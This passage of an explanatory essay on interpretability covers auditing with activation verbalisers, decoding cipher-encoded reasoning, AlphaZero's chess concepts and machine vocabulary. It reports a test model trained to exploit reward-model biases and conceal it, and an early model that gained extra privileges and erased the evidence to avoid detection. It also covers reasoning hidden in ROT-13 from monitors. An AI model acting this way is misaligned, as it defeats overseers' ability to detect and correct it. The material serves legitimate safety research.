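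Anthropic's own test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included an invented Oxford study of biases in *reward models*, programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit those biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated investigator without access to the training data discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. Some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study.

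This result is harder to interpret than the one for the secret words. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had in effect been trained on the invented study too. A description that named the study might have come partly from what the verbaliser had already learned rather than from the activation. That may not matter to an investigator who only wants to find the problem, but it does matter when judging whether the description is a translation.

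Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model encodes but doesn't give in its answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify writers' native languages, first from their essays and then from NLA descriptions of its own activations on those essays. They did the same for the age of bloggers and the period of old books. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B did better with the descriptions than with the text. This advantage depends on the model reading them being weak, though. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with only the text than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions.

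Explaining *why* a model acted is harder still. In another test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and a judge had to tell from the description whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers determined the correct answer by removing the mark and asking Qwen3-8B again. None of their improvements to NLAs helped with this test, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. In related work, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Either activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, or current methods don't extract it.

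Anthropic has continued to use NLAs when auditing new models. Bazzani and Mossing report that descriptions recorded during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 referred to a grader in cases where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions characterised the removal as avoiding detection. The transcript already showed the removal, so the descriptions added only an interpretation, which is the hardest kind of claim to verify.

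Compute also limits these audits. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model had invented a result, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the token that opened the assistant's turn.

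### Reasoning in a simple cipher

The most important claims in most of these descriptions can't be checked against a known answer. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, built a case where they can. They collected the written reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model on thousands of prompts and rewrote it in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet ("Paris" becomes "Cnevf"). They then trained the model to reason in this form while still answering in English. They tested it on 50 questions that described a famous person, such as the astronaut Sally Ride, without naming them, and asked for the capital of the state where that person was born or died. The model answered correctly 72% of the time.

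Fang and Marks used the *logit lens* to decode the reasoning. A language model's last operation turns its final activation into a probability for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies the same operation to an activation from an earlier layer. At layer 40, the results were mostly nonsense, but around layer 58, the most likely token was often the English word the model was about to write in cipher. With repeated words and uncertain guesses removed, one transcript included "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". A small language model then rewrote these fragments as normal English, and a larger one graded the result against the true reasoning.

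The method used no pairs of enciphered and plain text. Fang and Marks used their knowledge of the cipher only to produce the answer key. The link between the cipher and English was inside the model, whose middle layers still represented the content in the form it uses for writing English.

The cipher itself was easy to break, since a shift has only 26 possible keys and, by Shannon's formula, a codebreaker needs about two letters to identify the right one. The result is interesting because the activations revealed the message without anyone attacking the cipher. This may be largely because of how the model learned the code. It trained on enciphered versions of its own English reasoning, and the training changed it only slightly, so the easiest solution was probably to keep reasoning in English and convert the letters at the end. Fang and Marks warn that a code that develops through reinforcement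 learning could be more complicated and might not correspond to English words at all. The logit lens would still produce a most likely token at every step, and the paraphrasing model could still turn those tokens into a fluent paragraph. Without a known correct translation, it would be difficult to tell how much of that paragraph came from the activations.

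## Chess concepts that human language has no word for

A program that describes activations in English can report only what English can express. If a model relies on a property that nobody has named, the description will leave it out or replace it with something familiar. Chess is a good place to look for such properties because a human player and a chess program see exactly the same board, whereas a sperm whale perceives the world through echolocation, which humans lack. If the player's concepts differ from the program's, feature mismatch is therefore the likely reason.

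Much of this research uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network estimates the likely result and the best moves from a given position. A search procedure then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Together, the network and the search play better than any person.

### Human concepts in a self-taught player

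In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had rediscovered concepts that people already use. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. Many of these concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose scoring rules cover features such as king safety and piece mobility. The researchers wrote another 116. A computer can apply these rules to any position, so they could easily produce labelled examples.

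For each concept, they trained linear probes on the network's 20 main layers, using versions of the network saved throughout training. A penalty pushed each probe to use only a few of the 16,384 numbers in a layer. A score of 1 means the probe predicts the concept perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

Early in training, Stockfish's overall judgment of a position could barely be read from AlphaZero's network. The score for reading it began to rise substantially after 16,000 of the million training steps, passed 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000 and levelled off at 128,000. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, although the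 search could have worked this out.

The match was incomplete. Concepts involving pawns were often hard to predict, perhaps because there are many pawns on the board and the probe could use only a few numbers. Scores for threats and for the balance of material peaked in early layers and then dropped. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in a different chess network. Concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The paper describes this as a drift towards "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues point out that scores may also drop because a network uses a concept and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

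McGrath and colleagues found a simple explanation for some disagreements when they looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the estimate was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's scoring rules can leave this out because its search follows a series of captures to the end, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

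Some features still coincide even when every state is shared, because the rules of chess tie them together. If a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. No experiment can change the first fact without changing the second. The larger limitation is that a probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined.

### Concepts from AlphaZero's own choices

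In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes a method that needs no human labels.

It begins with a position and AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred continuation and several worse ones. If AlphaZero has a reason for its preference, some property should be stronger along the preferred line, or weaker if the plan is meant to avoid something. The method represents this property as a vector v and finds it by solving

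min ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activation after t moves of a worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, and keeping it small favours vectors that are mostly zeros. (As printed, the formula allows v to be zero everywhere, so the program presumably requires a minimum difference between the two sides.)

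For example, suppose an activation has three numbers and the required difference is 1. Subtracting the worse line's activation from the preferred line's gives (2, 0, −2). Both v = (0.5, 0, 0) and v = (0, 0, −0.5) satisfy the condition and are equally small, so we can't tell which number matters. If a comparison with another worse line gives (2, 0, 1), only the first still works. The researchers therefore compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves.

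To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers started from positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. They also focused on two late layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that grandmasters' games lacked. At layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and positions from grandmasters' games in 7,857. The difference is only 5%, and a direction is not necessarily a concept, so the count is more useful for deciding where to search than for showing that AlphaZero has superhuman knowledge.

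### Is the concept useful, and is it new?

Many of these vectors might each describe a quirk of one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another program could learn from them. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, other positions in which the vector also separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

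Students that studied prototypes did much better on unseen prototypes than students that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. For some concepts, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought a student to a level that took AlphaZero up to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both filters.

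The filter tests whether a concept is new by comparing the positions that arise in two collections of games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. An idea that grandmasters understand may still count as new if it rarely appears in their games because good opponents prevent it. The filter also can't detect whether chess writers already have a name for the idea.

### Four grandmasters, 13 concepts

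Four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles took part in the final test. Each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

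| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(For the fourth player, the paper prints 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would make the evidence for a gain very strong, but that error looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls, all in whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

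A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. The players may have learned a general lesson, such as to distrust the natural move, rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who constantly look for surprising ideas. But in their own experiment with programs, student programs that had studied the prototypes of one concept also improved on random positions, and by more than those that had trained on random positions. The prototypes seem to be good chess lessons in general, so part of the grandmasters' gain may be unrelated to the concepts the puzzles were supposed to teach.

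### Taught by example

The grandmasters never received a description of any concept. The method produces a vector and a set of positions, and the player has to work out what the positions have in common.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop somewhere else, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour encourages Black to advance the pawn, which weakens the defences around Black's king. White can then give up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was.

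Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained in ordinary chess terms that the move stopped a knight, protected a pawn and would help if the sacrifice came later. The grandmaster called the sacrifice "not natural", and solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

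Existing language was therefore good enough to explain each plan, but it is harder to explain what the plans share. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element isn't clear. They suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. This could describe much of good chess, and it wouldn't help a player find the bishop's detour.

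AlphaZero may group positions by a property that people haven't learned to see, or the vector may combine several familiar ideas that happen to occur together in its calculations. A student program could learn from the examples, which shows that the grouping is useful but not that it is a single concept.

### Animals, cages and mesh

Photographs allow a more direct measurement, because researchers have collected millions of human judgments about them. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories. People looked at three objects at a time and picked the odd one out, making 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. For the network, the researchers compared the activations for three photographs, found the most similar pair and counted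 the third photograph as its choice. They repeated this for 20 million sets of three, using 13 photographs of each object.

They then looked for a small set of properties, or *dimensions*, that could predict the choices. They gave each object a score of zero or more on every dimension and required most scores to be close to zero. A strawberry, for example, might score high on "food" and "red" and near zero on "vehicle". They used the same procedure for people's choices and the network's, so they could compare the results directly. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70.

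Two raters classified each dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, meaning that they concerned what an object is or what people know about it, and only a few mixed meaning with appearance. In the network, visual and mixed dimensions dominated. The raters found the nature of only five human dimensions and six network dimensions unclear. Four other networks also had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did, so the result wasn't peculiar to VGG-16. (The agents in image games may have relied on low-level features too, but nobody has tested that directly.)

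Similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 between people and the network, and the best-matched pair of dimensions reached 0.80. The most useful finding for translation is that some pairs that seemed to mean the same thing did not. One network dimension looked like "animal", but it gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Another looked like "string" but included other thin, curved objects. Standard checks missed these mismatches. When the researchers highlighted the parts of a photograph that influenced a dimension, or generated images to maximise it, the results fitted the human label. They found the mismatches only when they looked for images that scored high on one dimension of a pair and low on the other.

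An interpreter who labelled the network's dimension "animal" would therefore be right about the clearest examples but wrong about many others. People and the network also often chose the same odd one out for different reasons, so comparing their choices would not have exposed the error.

The study compares human judgments with a network's activations, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may use meaning to decide which object doesn't belong even if their visual system relies heavily on appearance. The size of the mismatch also depends on training. CLIP, which learned from captions, had a smaller visual bias than VGG-16. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024) used the same task with ChatGPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which was given the pictures. It found concepts much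 closer to human ones, as we would expect from models that learned from human language.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 visual dimensions in networks with different structures and training goals, and found that the networks shared some of them. The shared dimensions included both simple image statistics and semantic properties. A property that many networks learn is probably a better candidate for a name than one that appears in only one network.

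Another response is to change the network. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a vision system that can identify hundreds of car models but misses that cars and aeroplanes are both large metal vehicles. It presents a method for making such systems organise objects more as people do, and reports that the method also makes them more robust. But retraining a network on human concepts replaces part of its internal code without translating it. In chess, this might remove the ideas that made AlphaZero worth studying.

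### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words, or *neologisms*, for concepts that only humans or only models have. A good neologism would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information. Kim also worked on both AlphaZero studies.

To create a neologism, researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train its embedding on examples of the behaviour the word should produce. The rest of the model stays the same, so the word has to work with concepts the model can already represent. Hewitt and colleagues made one neologism that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made repeated answers more varied.

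*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) extended the method and asked models to explain the new words. The questions included what kind of response a word described and how the model would plan such a response. Not every question produced a useful explanation, so the researchers combined the answers to many questions and used Gemini to summarise them. One word was trained to produce incorrect answers, starting from a copy of the embedding for "single". The model explained that the word called for incorrect answers, although "single" doesn't suggest that meaning.

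Neologisms also worked well for controlling several properties at once. The researchers combined three concepts, "short", "numerical" and "likely". Neologisms succeeded more often than ordinary prompts that contained a few examples, especially in combinations that included "likely", the most complex of the three.

These results show that a new word can control a model's answers precisely. They are weaker evidence that new words help people understand a machine's own concepts, because people chose the concepts, such as short or incorrect answers, and already understood them. A harder test would start with a vector that has no agreed description, such as one of AlphaZero's, and check whether a word for it helped people understand it.

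### Would a longer description be enough?

One could object that new words are unnecessary, because existing language can describe any feature given enough words. For example, a beginner who has never heard the word "zugzwang" can understand "a position in which every available move makes things worse". The concepts that McGrath and colleagues tested, however technical they sounded, all had exact definitions in computer code. And the model that learned a word for incorrect answers could explain that word in plain English.

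The objection is literally correct, because we could write down the vector. Suppose a concept uses 100 of the 16,384 numbers in a layer, and we round each to one of 16 levels. Identifying those 100 numbers takes about 875 bits, and recording their values takes another 400. If a letter of English carries 1 to 1.5 bits, the total of 1,275 bits is equivalent to roughly 850 to 1,300 letters, or one long paragraph. But the paragraph would be useless to anyone without AlphaZero's network, because the numbers have meaning only in relation to it.

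So the length of a description may matter less than what its reader already knows. The evidence on length weakly supports this. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions improve the agreement between image and language models only up to a point, and descriptions of language-model activations also leave some of the variance unexplained. Neither result shows that language had reached a limit, because in both cases the writer may have left out something that English could have expressed.

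A new word depends on its audience in the same way. If two grandmasters had learned to recognise the idea behind the bishop's detour, a name would let them discuss it without setting up a board, but someone who hadn't studied the examples would learn nothing from it. The title of Hewitt and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong if it means that existing words can never express a machine's concepts. It is more convincing if it means that existing words are inconvenient, since people can't easily reason with an idea that takes a page to state each time.

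The grandmaster study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge a written explanation could convey, because no player received one. To measure what the examples add, a new study could give some players the puzzles, some a careful description, and some both. Another group, given unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, would show how much of the improvement was general.
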